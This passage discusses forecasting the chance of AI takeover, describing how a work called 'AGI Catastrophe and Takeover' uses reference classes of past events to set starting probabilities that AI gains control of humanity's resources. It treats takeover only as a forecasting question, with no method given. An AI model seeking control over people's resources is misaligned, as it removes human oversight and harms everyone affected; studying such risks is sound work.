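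Historical comparisons have the same problem, though they add some evidence. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* starts from *reference classes*, groups of past cases that might resemble the arrival of human-level AI. Depending on the class, the starting probability that AI gains control of humanity's present resources ranges from 5% to 60%, with an average of about 16–26%. Choosing a class means judging which past events AI most resembles, so a forecaster who thinks of AI as a new and more capable species will start far higher than one with the same data who thinks of it as another invention.
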